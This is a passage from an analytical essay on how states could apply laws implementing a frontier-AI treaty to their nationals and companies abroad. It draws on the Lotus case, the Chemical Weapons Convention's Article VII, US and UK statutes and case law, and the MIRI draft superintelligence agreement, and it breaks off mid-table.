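# Nationality-based extraterritorial jurisdiction in laws implementing an AI treaty

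## When a state may regulate conduct outside its borders

Extraterritorial jurisdiction is a state's power to apply its law to people, companies and events outside its territory. One form, nationality jurisdiction (also called active personality), covers a state's own citizens and companies wherever they act. Both matter for any future treaty on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because a developer can spread the work of building such a model over several countries.

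Suppose a state joins a treaty banning a certain kind of training run, and its ban covers every data centre on its soil. A company founded in that state rents chips in a country that has not joined the treaty and has no such ban, and its engineers start a banned run remotely from inside the home state. Whether the company has broken any law depends on how the home state worded its statute and how far international law allowed that statute to reach.

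A training run is the computation that sets an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Its size is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. For many language models, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, so 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens give about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26. Developers plan the computation in advance, so they know before they start whether a rule with such a threshold covers the run, but the threshold does not tie the run to a particular place. Twenty thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would reach 10^26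 FLOP in about 58 days, and neither the engineers nor the company's registered office need be in the same country as the chips.

### From treaty to implementing law

A treaty binds the states that join it. The Permanent Court of International Justice reasoned in 1927 that international law governs relations between independent states and that its rules come from those states' consent. The non-party in the example therefore owes nothing under the treaty, and the company owes nothing under it directly. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) gives a present-day example: the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons has 193 member states but cannot make a private AI company in San Francisco hand over its model evaluations.

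The home state needs an implementing law to reach the company. This is a national statute that turns the state's treaty duties into rules for people and firms. Some constitutions make a ratified treaty part of domestic law without further legislation, but even there a prosecutor can do little with a clause that binds only governments, defines no offence and sets no penalty. The statute must define the offence, set the penalty, and specify whom it covers and where it applies.

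The Council of Europe's convention on AI (Council of Europe, 2024) leaves parties much room to decide how to regulate private actors. Article 3 obliges parties to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For all other private actors, a party must "address" the risks and state in a declaration how it will do so. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the declarations. Norway will apply the convention's own principles and obligations to private actors. The European Union will rely on its AI Act for private actors who place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the Union. That wording covers private actors according to where the systems are sold or used, and does not mention European companies that act elsewhere.

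The convention would do little about frontier training in any case. Article 3 excludes most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, including ordinary training runs. The convention is also not in force. Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It then enters into force at the start of the month following a three-month wait, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union. Even with four more ratifications the next day, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

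No treaty on frontier AI is in force. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin discussions on a multilateral "AI Risk Management Framework" with independent evaluation of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He wanted it ready within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026), and he told the Security Council the next day that accountability must also extend to the companies (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The United States had taken a different approach in September, when President Trump and a group of technology executives reached an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly self-regulation. Evidence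 on how far an implementing law could reach therefore has to come from draft texts, treaties on other subjects, and the AI and export-control law that states already apply.

### Prescribing, adjudicating, enforcing

"Jurisdiction" covers several powers, and international law treats them differently. The usual American summary is the Restatement of the Law, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practitioners, publishes. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert 2021) sets out the definitions in the Restatement's fourth edition (2018). Prescriptive jurisdiction is the authority to make law that applies to given persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply that law to someone, chiefly through courts and tribunals. Enforcement jurisdiction is the authority to compel people to comply.

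In the example, the home state prescribes when its legislature extends the ban to runs abroad, and it adjudicates when its court hears the case against the company. If it sent inspectors into the foreign data centre or seized the chips there, it would be enforcing on another state's soil, which requires that state's consent. A law can therefore validly cover conduct that the state's officials have no right to go and stop. The home state could still collect a fine from the company's bank account at home, or arrest the chief executive at its own airport.

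The authority for this split is the Lotus case. On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer Lotus struck the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, a French lieutenant named Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that allowed the trial. Turkey answered that it could hold the trial as long as no rule forbade it. The judges of the Permanent Court of International Justice divided equally, and the President's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

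In the judgment, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power "in any form" on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty allows it. The court also held that a state may, on its own territory, legislate about acts abroad and try people for them. International law gives it "a wide measure of discretion" to do so, limited only by specific prohibitions.

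Lawyers have never agreed on how far to trust the discretion that Lotus gave states. In *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, one of the judges objected to the idea that states may do anything that treaty or custom does not prohibit. States seldom rely on this discretion, according to Ryngaert's survey of the field, *International jurisdiction law*. When they legislate for conduct abroad, they tend to name a recognised ground, as a Harvard research project proposed in 1935. Section 407 of the 2018 Restatement requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates. States later reversed the Lotus outcome on ship collisions through the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which reserves such prosecutions to the flag state and the state of the accused person's nationality. A government that drafted an AI statute based on Lotus alone would be taking an unnecessary risk, since recognised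 grounds are available.

### The grounds for prescribing

Territory is the firmest basis for jurisdiction. A state may ban a training run in a data centre on its soil, whoever owns the company. Disagreement starts when only part of the conduct happens there. Criminal law generally lets a state claim jurisdiction over an offence that began or ended on its territory. If engineers in their home state run the training on chips rented abroad, its prosecutor can therefore argue that the offence began at home, without relying on the engineers' nationality. That argument is no longer available if the engineers move abroad too.

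American courts have sometimes based jurisdiction on much weaker territorial links. One court accepted jurisdiction in a foreign-bribery case because emails had passed through a server in the United States, and another did so in a sanctions case because an American bank had cleared the dollar payments. Ryngaert finds such links problematic because the people involved could hardly foresee that American law would apply, though he adds that other states have protested little. A statute that extended jurisdiction to every training run whose data crossed a domestic server would invite the same criticism.

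Under the nationality principle, a state may forbid its citizens to direct a banned training run in a foreign laboratory. Ryngaert calls the principle classic and largely uncontested. Many states apply it only to serious offences or require double criminality, meaning that the act must also be a crime in the country where it took place. Ryngaert finds no sign that international law demands either restriction. An implementing law with a double-criminality test would not cover a company that does a banned run on chips rented in a non-party country where the run is not a crime.

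The rule allowing nationality jurisdiction is more secure than its justification. The traditional account is that citizens enjoy their state's protection abroad and owe it obedience in return. Ryngaert finds this only partly convincing, because a crime in another country need not disturb order at home. He gives more weight to the risk that offenders will reoffend when they return, and to the host state's expectation that the home state will take responsibility for its nationals. A host state that sought to attract a data centre and wants a training run to go ahead is unlikely to have that expectation. Ryngaert also discusses a duty towards potential victims wherever they live, which better suits a treaty about global risk.

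States also apply nationality jurisdiction to companies, and regulating the foreign activities of a locally incorporated firm has drawn little objection. Other states object more when a state treats its companies' foreign subsidiaries as its own nationals, as American sanctions rules do. The European Community protested against this theory of control in 1982, but the United States kept it. How far a state may regulate companies abroad therefore depends largely on corporate nationality, the legal link that makes a company count as that state's own.

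The effects doctrine is the claim that a state may regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects on its territory. It would clearly cover an attack on a country's hospitals using an AI model trained and operated abroad. The doctrine developed in competition law, where a cartel in one country can raise prices in another, and it caused repeated clashes between the United States and Europe in the later twentieth century. Its legal standing remains disputed. The 2018 Restatement has a separate section on it, which H2O's *Territorial Principle* reproduces. Ryngaert treats it as a stretched form of territorial jurisdiction and argues that in criminal law an effect alone is too weak a connection to justify jurisdiction.

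The doctrine is even harder to apply to a ban on training, because a training run does not affect other countries until somebody uses, sells or steals the model, or loses control of it. The 1987 *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* covered conduct that "has or is intended to have" a substantial effect, whereas the 2018 section covers conduct that has one. A developer who plans to sell an office assistant does not intend a catastrophe, and a risk of future harm does not fit easily under either wording. Market-access rules avoid this difficulty because they bind a foreign firm for offering its product in the state's market, and the sale takes place on the state's territory.

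The protective principle lets a state regulate foreign acts that threaten its security or government functions, even if they have no direct effect on its territory. The standard examples are espionage and counterfeiting the state's currency. Training a model abroad to break into a country's military command network would probably qualify. The principle is settled for a few offences but uncertain beyond them, because international law largely lets each state define its own security. China used that latitude in its 2020 national security law for Hong Kong, which covers offences that non-residents commit outside Hong Kong. A government could call every large training run abroad a threat to its security, but rival states could then make the same claim about training runs in its data centres.

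The universality principle requires no connection between the crime and the prosecuting state. It rests on the gravity of the crime, and the accepted cases include piracy, genocide, war crimes and torture. Applied to AI, it would let a state arrest a visiting foreigner for a banned training run in a third country. No customary rule supports that today. A treaty could oblige its parties to prosecute or extradite such a person, but according to Ryngaert, such a duty applies only between the parties and does not extend to nationals of states that never ratified. A frontier AI treaty would have the most trouble reaching those nationals. Ryngaert also lists the victim's nationality as a ground for jurisdiction, arguably the most controversial one, but a training run seldom has an identifiable victim.

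It is also unsettled whether a further test of reasonableness limits all these grounds. The 1987 Restatement treated reasonableness as a requirement of customary international law, while the 2018 edition treats it only as a principle American courts use to interpret American statutes. Ryngaert agrees that state practice is too sparse to establish a customary rule, but he would still derive a limit from general principles such as non-intervention and the ban on abuse of rights.

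### Permission, duty and the phrase "within its jurisdiction"

All of these grounds are permissive, so customary law allows the home state either to ban its company's run abroad or to do nothing. A duty to act has to come from a treaty, and treaties differ on whether they impose one. The UN Torture Convention obliges each party to establish jurisdiction over torture by its nationals, wherever it happens. Ryngaert notes that the UN Convention against Corruption makes nationality-based jurisdiction optional, except where the suspect is on the party's territory and the party refuses extradition solely because the suspect is its national. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains an express duty concerning nationals abroad.

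Even if a state is both permitted and obliged to regulate conduct abroad, its implementing law will not achieve this if it is silent on where it applies. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise (2018 Restatement, section 404). An American ban on training runs above some threshold would probably not apply abroad if the text didn't address foreign conduct, even if its sponsors meant it to.

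The wording of the treaty itself can create the same doubt. If it requires each party to prohibit covered training runs "within its jurisdiction", the phrase could mean the party's territory, perhaps with its ships and other areas under its control, or it could mean everything the party has the power to regulate, including its nationals abroad. The Lotus judgment uses the word in both senses in consecutive paragraphs. The judges call jurisdiction "certainly territorial" when discussing the exercise of power on foreign soil, and a few lines later they use the word for a state's authority over acts that took place abroad.

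Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. In an AI treaty, context and purpose could support different readings. The purpose of stopping dangerous models from being built anywhere would favour the wide reading. But if the neighbouring clauses dealt with inspecting data centres "within its jurisdiction", the context would favour the narrow one, because inspectors can only go where the party controls the territory. The European Court of Human Rights took an essentially territorial view of similar words in Banković (2001), though that case concerned whom a state must protect, which is a different question from whose conduct it must forbid.

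The two readings give opposite results for the company with the rented chips. If "within its jurisdiction" means territory, and the offence counts as happening where the chips are, the home state meets its obligation by banning such runs on its own territory. If the phrase includes nationals abroad, the home state breaches the treaty until its statute covers them. The drafters could settle the point by adding "and by its nationals, wherever they act".

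## What the Chemical Weapons Convention requires for nationals abroad

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans its parties from developing, producing, acquiring, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons. Article VII requires each party to apply the ban to private individuals, including its own nationals abroad. The Convention also regulates a large, lawful chemical industry, which makes it a closer precedent for frontier AI than most arms treaties.

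### Article VII clause by clause

Article VII first places a general duty on each party to adopt the measures needed to implement the Convention, "in accordance with its constitutional processes". *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), a note by the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's oversight body, starts from the premise that the Convention is not self-executing, so every party needs an implementing law. The article then sets out three specific duties.

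Subparagraph (a) requires each party to prohibit natural persons (human beings) and legal persons (companies and other organisations) from doing what the Convention forbids states to do. The ban must cover the party's whole territory and "any other place under its jurisdiction as recognized by international law". The party must impose the ban through penal legislation, which in the OPCW's view may carry either criminal or administrative sanctions. Because "jurisdiction" here describes a place, such as a ship flying the state's flag, it is hard to read the phrase as covering a citizen in a foreign city.

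Subparagraph (b) forbids a party to permit banned activity "in any place under its control". That wording covers places a state controls without legal title, such as territory its army occupies.

Subparagraph (c), the nationality clause, requires each party to extend the penal legislation it enacted under (a) to banned activity "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality, in conformity with international law". Customary law permits states to do this but does not require it.

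The duty covers only natural persons, as the OPCW note states. If a company incorporated in a party makes nerve agent at a foreign plant, the party must be able to punish its citizens who work there. Article VII(1)(c) does not require it to be able to punish the company or the plant's foreign employees, even those who lived in the party's territory for years and moved abroad for the job.

Article I narrows this gap because it also bans assisting, encouraging or inducing anyone to do what the Convention prohibits. A company whose directors order or finance the foreign plant from head office is arguably assisting on home territory, where (a) does cover legal persons. The company falls outside the law the Convention requires only if the decisions, the money and the staff are all abroad. Under an AI treaty with the same wording, the company with rented foreign chips and engineers at home would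 come under the territorial clause. It could escape that clause by setting up a foreign branch that hires local engineers and makes its own decisions.

The phrase "in conformity with international law" most naturally refers to existing limits under that law. A party may not arrest its citizen in another country without that country's consent, and it must respect the immunity of a citizen who serves as another state's minister or as an international official. The phrase does not make the duty depend on the law of the country where the citizen acts. According to the OPCW note, the implementing law must explicitly cover nationals abroad.

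Article VII(2) obliges parties to cooperate and to give each other "the appropriate form of legal assistance". The OPCW note lists what a prosecutor might request, including witness statements, searches, documents and extradition. States often give such help only if the act is a crime in both countries. This requirement is a small obstacle for chemical weapons, since only four states (Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan) are outside the Convention and parties have to criminalise the same acts. It would be a much larger obstacle for an AI treaty with twenty parties, because a non-party hosting the data centre would have no duty under the treaty to cooperate, and the training run would probably be legal there.

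Some parties have gone further than the nationality clause requires. In a letter to the United Nations, the OPCW (2014) took the view that the Convention neither requires nor prohibits universal jurisdiction, under which a state may try a foreigner for an act in a third country. It reported that most parties had kept to the Convention's explicit requirements, and that it had found no case of a state using its chemical weapons law to prosecute the use of such weapons under universal jurisdiction.

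### How states wrote the clause into law

The model law that the OPCW's preparatory commission circulated in 1996 covers nationals abroad in one sentence, which the OPCW note reprints. The sentence follows the list of prohibitions and provides that the article "extends to acts or omissions by a national" of the state outside its territory. It does not define "national", so a state that copied it would have to look elsewhere in its law to determine whether the term includes companies.

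The American statute is section 229 of title 18, which is part of the U.S. Code's *Chapter 11B—Chemical Weapons*. Subsection (c) lists four situations in which the ban applies:

- the conduct takes place in the United States;
- a national of the United States commits it abroad;
- the victim is a national of the United States who is abroad;
- the target is property that the federal government owns, leases or uses, in any country.

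The Convention requires only the first two. Congress added the others, which would cover a foreigner who attacked Americans or an American embassy overseas.

Whether section 229 covers an American company's conduct abroad depends on two definitions in the U.S. Code's *Chapter 11B—Chemical Weapons* (2011). "Person" includes corporations, so a company can commit the offence. But "national of the United States" takes its meaning from immigration law, where it is a citizen or someone who owes the country permanent allegiance. That definition fits human beings much better than companies. On the natural reading, the statute covers an American company that makes a chemical weapon abroad only if part of the conduct happens in the United States or if the victims or the target are American. Congress thus appears to have adopted both the Convention's duty to cover nationals abroad and its limit to natural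 persons.

Section 3 of the British *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* covers companies as well as individuals. The Act's ban applies to acts "in the United Kingdom or elsewhere", and outside the country it binds British nationals, Scottish partnerships, and companies and other bodies incorporated anywhere in the United Kingdom. The section also lists which categories of British nationality count, and it lets prosecutors bring a case about conduct abroad anywhere in the country, which settles in advance which court can hear it. A company could still try to avoid the Act by incorporating in a British overseas territory. The government can prevent this by order, and *The Chemical Weapons (Overseas Territories) Order 2005* applies the ban abroad to bodies incorporated under the law of the territory concerned.

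According to the OPCW note, Sweden's criminal code allows its courts to try a crime against the Convention wherever it happened and whatever the offender's nationality. By 2014 the OPCW knew of five more states with the same approach: Belgium, Finland, Indonesia, Liberia and Switzerland.

For an AI treaty, the British text is the most useful of the three. It expressly covers companies, links them to the state by incorporation, which anyone can check in a public register, and does not apply to foreigners abroad. The usual justification for a law as broad as Sweden's is the gravity of the crime, and that argument would be hard to make for an unlicensed training run. A weakness of the British test is that a company can choose where to incorporate.

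### What happens when the statute is silent

*Morrison v. National Australia Bank Ltd* (2010), decided by the U.S. Supreme Court, is the leading modern case on the American presumption that a federal statute applies only within the United States. Australian investors who had bought an Australian bank's shares outside the United States sued under an American securities law that did not mention foreign transactions. For decades, lower courts had asked in such cases whether Congress would have wanted the law to apply. The Supreme Court rejected that approach and ruled against the investors, holding that a statute does not apply abroad unless it clearly indicates that it does.

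*The Presumption Against Extraterritoriality in Two Steps* (Dodge, 2016) sets out the method that Morrison established. A court first looks for a clear indication that the statute applies abroad. If it finds none, it asks whether the case involves a domestic application of the statute, which depends on where the conduct that the statute focuses on took place. If an American ban on training runs did not mention foreign conduct, the case of the engineers at home and the chips abroad would depend on this second question. The violation would have happened at the data centre if the statute focused on the computation, but in the United States if it focused on the developer's decision to train. Lawyers could argue for years about the statute's focus, but a sentence in the statute would settle the question.

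One such sentence may not be enough for a statute with several parts. In RJR Nabisco v. European Community (2016), the European Community sued an American tobacco company under a racketeering law for allegedly taking part in an international money-laundering scheme. As *The Scope and Limitations of the Presumption Against Extraterritoriality* (2016) recounts, the Supreme Court found a clear, affirmative indication that the law's substantive provisions covered foreign conduct, because some of the offences the law builds on expressly apply abroad. But the court tested the section on private lawsuits separately and held that it covered only injuries suffered in the United States. An AI statute might contain a ban, a licence requirement, a duty to report and a right for injured people to sue, and its drafters would be wise to state the reach of each.

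Criminal statutes may follow a looser rule. Clopton (2011) notes that the Supreme Court had not addressed the criminal side since United States v. Bowman (1922), when it seemed to make an exception to the presumption against extraterritoriality. That case concerned fraud against a government-owned shipping company. Keenan and Shroff (2014), in *Taking the Presumption Against Extraterritoriality Seriously in Criminal Cases*, argue that the Court's recent decisions should restrict criminal statutes too. A ban on training runs does not much resemble a law against defrauding the government, so a prosecutor could not count on Bowman. Section 229 avoids the dispute because subsection (c) states where it applies.

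### United States v. Park

Even when a statute explicitly applies abroad, an American defendant can still argue that Congress had no power to enact it. In *United States of America v. Joseph Ricky Park* (2019), the D.C. Circuit considered that argument against a law based on a treaty. Park, an American citizen with an earlier conviction for child sexual abuse, had lived mostly abroad since the 1990s. Prosecutors charged him with abusing a child and producing child pornography in Vietnam in 2015. The statute covers American citizens and permanent residents who reside in a foreign country, "either temporarily or permanently". A trial judge dismissed the indictment, ruling that Congress could not regulate such conduct abroad, and the government appealed.

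On appeal, the D.C. Circuit reinstated the case. The United States had joined a UN protocol against the sale and sexual exploitation of children, and under the Constitution Congress may pass laws that are rationally related to carrying out a valid treaty. The protocol provides only that a party "may" establish jurisdiction over its nationals' offences, but the court held that a law covering citizens abroad implemented it. Because the protocol sets "a floor, not a ceiling", the court also upheld the part of the law on non-commercial abuse, which the protocol does not specifically address.

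The D.C. Circuit reasoned in part that when domestic law creates or worsens a risk to treaty partners, the power to implement the treaty extends to dealing with that risk. Stricter policing of sex offenders in the United States had led some of them to move to countries with weaker controls. Congress could make a similar case for an AI treaty if a domestic ban pushed training runs offshore.

An earlier version of the statute covered citizens who travelled in foreign commerce and then committed an offence. Courts doubted whether this wording included Americans who had settled abroad, so Congress added the words about residence in 2013. An AI statute that covered nationals who "travel" to work on a banned training run would raise the same doubt about engineers who had emigrated.

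A second federal appeal court has reached the same result. Micky Rife, an American citizen, abused two girls in Cambodia years after travelling there. The Sixth Circuit considered whether Congress has plenary power over citizens' conduct after they travel overseas, but upheld his conviction on the narrower ground that Congress has the power to implement treaties, as The Federal Docket's *United States v. Rife* (2022) reports. The court treated his conduct as non-commercial, unlike activity that Congress might reach through its power over foreign commerce. Commercial AI training is economic activity, so an American AI statute could probably rest on the commerce power too, and would depend less on the treaty than these prosecutions did.

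Park is good precedent for applying a law to citizens abroad, but it was an easy case internationally because Vietnam had joined the same protocol, appears to have helped with the arrest, and did not object to the prosecution. A country outside the AI treaty might well object to a prosecution over a training run that it wanted on its territory. The defendant in Park was also an individual, so the court had no reason to consider companies.

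Bond v. United States (2014) leaves some doubt about the treaty power itself. Prosecutors had used section 229, the chemical weapons statute, against a woman who spread irritant chemicals on a romantic rival's door handle and mailbox. The Supreme Court read the statute as not covering such a local crime and did not decide the constitutional question, but three of the nine justices would have held the statute unconstitutional as applied to her.

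### How many states have complied

Early compliance with the nationality clause was poor. In November 1998, more than 18 months after it took effect, the Convention had 119 parties. Only 40 had informed the OPCW about their implementing measures, and some of those texts were still being translated. The OPCW note found that only 18 of the texts reviewed extended penal law to nationals abroad. The note does not give the number reviewed, which cannot have been more than 40. The 18 states made up 15% of all parties.

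Most of the improvement came in the next thirteen years. The OPCW counted 114 parties (61%) with such a law by April 2011 and 121 (64%) by April 2014. The OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) gives 126 (65%). The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that by 31 July 2025, 28 years after the duty took effect, 132 of 193 parties (68%) had fully extended their penal law to nationals abroad and nine more had done so in part. The other 52 had reported nothing that counted as an extension.

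The shortfall is partly a general failure to legislate, since 27 parties had reported no implementing law of any kind in 2025. Other parties had penalties for the chemical weapons offences but had not extended them to nationals abroad. There were at least 20 of these in 2019, when, according to the OPCW, 146 parties had full penalties and 126 had extended their law to nationals abroad.

These figures are less reliable than they look because they rest on governments' own reports. In 2025 the OPCW received replies from 136 parties and generally left the others' status unchanged. Blank entries can also be misleading. The 2019 table has no mark for China under extraterritoriality, yet China's Criminal Law generally covers crimes its citizens commit abroad, though authorities may choose not to pursue minor ones. Whether that satisfies Article VII depends on how strictly one applies the OPCW's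 1998 view that the implementing law must be explicit.

The record suggests that drafters of an AI treaty should not assume that parties will legislate promptly just because the treaty requires it. But the overall percentage of parties with laws in place would matter less for AI than for chemicals. Many countries have a chemical industry, and a small group could make a crude chemical weapon almost anywhere. Very few states are home to companies that can afford a frontier training run, so the treaty would depend mostly on whether those states had passed good laws. The drafters could make entry into force conditional on those states passing them.

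### "Must", "may" and silence in other treaties

Other treaties deal with nationals abroad in different ways, as the table shows. The children's protocol is the one from Park.

| Treaty | Duty concerning nationals abroad | Companies acting abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII(1)(c) | Must extend penal law to them | No duty |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, Article III(1)(c) | Must prohibit them from testing | No duty |
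| OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, Article 4(2) | Must cover foreign bribery if the state already prosecutes nationals for offences abroad | Depends on whether national law treats companies as nationals |
| Children's protocol, Article 4(2) | May establish jurisdiction | Not mentioned in the clause |
| Anti-personnel landmine convention, Article 9 | Nationality not mentioned | Unclear |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | Nationality not mentioned | Unclear |

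The test ban treaty, which is not in force, nearly copies the chemical weapons text and also limits the clause to natural persons. But it requires each party to "prohibit" tests by its nationals without specifying penal legislation. Similar wording in an AI treaty would allow a state to rely on civil fines or the loss of a licence.

The OECD convention obliges its parties to criminalise the bribery of foreign officials, but its duty to cover nationals abroad is conditional. A state that can prosecute its nationals for offences abroad must extend that jurisdiction to foreign bribery "according to the same principles". A state whose criminal law is strictly territorial does not have to change it, although Article 4(4) requires every party to review whether its basis for jurisdiction is effective and to take remedial steps if it is not. Article 2 requires each party to make legal persons liable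 for bribery, in accordance with its own legal principles. This design made it easier for states with different legal traditions to join, but it means that the same bribe abroad may be a crime for one party's nationals and not for another's. In an AI treaty, such a difference would give companies a reason to base themselves in some member states rather than others.

The landmine convention requires each party to suppress banned activity "by persons or on territory under its jurisdiction or control". Because this wording lists persons separately from territory, a lawyer can argue that nationals abroad are persons under the state's jurisdiction. The Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit and prevent banned activity within its territory or "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". This raises the same question as the rented-chips example, in almost the same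 words, and the convention does not resolve it.

The UK's *Biological Weapons Act 1974* did not apply to British people abroad until Parliament amended it in 2001, whereas the British chemical weapons statute covered them from the start. This is probably partly because the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to extend their criminal law to nationals abroad and the Biological Weapons Convention does not. But the 2001 amendment was also part of an anti-terrorism law passed after the attacks of 11 September.

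A permissive treaty clause can still lead to legislation if someone keeps asking for it. When the United States ratified the children's protocol, it chose not to extend its law to all offences by its citizens abroad. The D.C. Circuit recounts that the UN's children's rights committee criticised this gap in 2008 and again in 2013, the year Congress added the words about residence. In 2016 the American government cited the revised statute as evidence that it was fulfilling its responsibilities. A reporting system backed by an expert body may therefore matter nearly as much as whether the clause says "may" or "must".

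### From a weapons ban to a licensed industry

Article VII(1)(c) concerns prohibited activities. Much of what states might agree on for frontier AI would instead regulate lawful activity. For example, companies could train large models if they obtained a licence, reported the run and passed certain tests. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for lawful activity mostly follow territory. Article VI(2), as quoted by the OPCW, requires each party to ensure that toxic chemicals are used only for permitted purposes "within its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction or control". The operator of a chemical plant reports to the state where the plant is located, whoever owns it, and that state can send inspectors. Parties do not have to collect reports on plants that their citizens run abroad.

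That division of labour works because nearly every country is a party. If a German company opens a plant in Brazil, Brazil declares it. Under an AI treaty with few parties, the host country would often have no such duty, and a purely territorial licensing system would not cover any run in a non-party state.

The Convention has a stricter rule for its most dangerous substances, which drafters of an AI treaty could adopt. Schedule 1 lists chemicals such as sarin that have few uses except as weapons, though parties may allow small amounts for medical, research and protective purposes. Under the Convention's annex on verification, parties may not produce, acquire, retain or use these chemicals "outside the territories of States Parties", even for those purposes. The OPCW treats this as one of the prohibitions that national law must apply to private persons, with criminal penalties. On that reading,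 the nationality clause also covers this prohibition, and a party's citizen may not make sarin in a non-party state even for medical research. An AI treaty could similarly bar parties' nationals and companies from carrying out covered training runs outside the parties' territories. A run inside another party's territory would need only that party's licence, so companies would not have to apply twice.

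Copying the rest of subparagraph (c) would be a mistake, because it puts the duty on the wrong people. Punishing a chemist makes sense because one chemist can make a weapon, but a frontier training run is the work of a company, and only the company can apply for a licence, keep the records and pay for the tests. A clause limited to natural persons would expose individual engineers to prosecution but not their employer. It would also catch a citizen who emigrated years ago and now does an ordinary job for a foreign developer in a non-party state. The British approach of naming companies deals with the first problem, and limiting personal liability to those who direct or approve a run would deal with much of the second.

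Defining the offence would also be harder under an AI treaty. Under the Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose, so guilt depends largely on intention. A licensing offence depends on whether a run exceeded a threshold and whether the right authority had approved it, so people can commit one by miscalculating or filing a form late. The Convention's preparatory commission wanted penalties severe enough to deter, and noted that some draft laws provided for life imprisonment. That penalty suits offences involving nerve gas but is too severe for a missing report. States can set lighter penalties, since the OPCW accepts administrative sanctions as penal legislation and reports that some states attached them to minor offences.

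Requiring companies to report their foreign training runs is fairly easy to justify. The home state would be asking for documents that its own company has or can obtain, and it would not have to send anyone into a foreign data centre. The company might object that the host state forbids it to hand over technical data, or that two governments would count the same run twice. The home state could avoid the double count by requiring reports on foreign runs only when they take place in non-party states. Fines would also need to be higher than the civil penalty for violating section 229, which is at most $100,000 per violation and trivial next to the cost of a frontier training run.

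## What draft AI treaties say about nationals and firms abroad

Researchers and campaigners, not governments, have written the fullest draft treaties on frontier AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and reports that their number was growing. These drafts aren't binding, but they matter because negotiators tend to start from existing wording, and a phrase such as "within its jurisdiction" can pass from a draft into a treaty without anyone deciding what it means.

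The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, published in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, with notes on each, and aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely. Its challenge inspections and dispute procedure are modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it leaves out the clause on citizens abroad in that convention's Article VII, and none of its articles mentions nationality.

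The omission may be an oversight. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version of the text from If Anyone Builds It, the drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" and expect experts to review the wording. The omission would still have practical consequences, because the agreement would begin with the United States and China and other states would join later, so almost every country would start as a non-party.

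### The thresholds

Under the MIRI draft, parties must ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. They must also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further, because many powerful models can already be downloaded freely and cannot be recalled. Runs above 10^22 FLOP but within those limits must be reported in advance and approved by inspectors. Smaller runs are not subject to oversight.

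These limits are low. The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The twenty thousand chips in the earlier example would reach that figure in about 14 hours. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP in about a week. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, compares a cluster of that size to the one at a well-funded university laboratory. A rule on nationals abroad would therefore affect academics at foreign universities as well as the largest companies.

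The head of the agreement's technical body may also change the limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it for longer. If an implementing law simply referred to the current limit, a citizen's lawful run abroad could become an offence as soon as the limit changed. The law would need a rule on publishing changes and probably a short grace period for runs in progress.

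### "Any entity within its jurisdiction"

The draft uses several phrases for the reach of its duties, and they do not all limit the same thing.

| Provision | Wording | What the wording limits |
|---|---|---|
| Article I, superintelligence | "within their borders and jurisdictions" | Where the development happens |
| Article IV(1), training | "any entity within its jurisdiction" | Who conducts the run |
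| Article VIII(3)(a), monitored research | "within its jurisdiction" | Where the research happens |
| Article VIII(3)(b), banned research | "any entity within its jurisdiction" | Who does the research |
| Article VIII(4), assistance | "Parties" | Who must not assist (states only, with no limit of place) |
| Article IX(1)(b), penalties | "domestic researchers and organizations" | Whom the state must deter |

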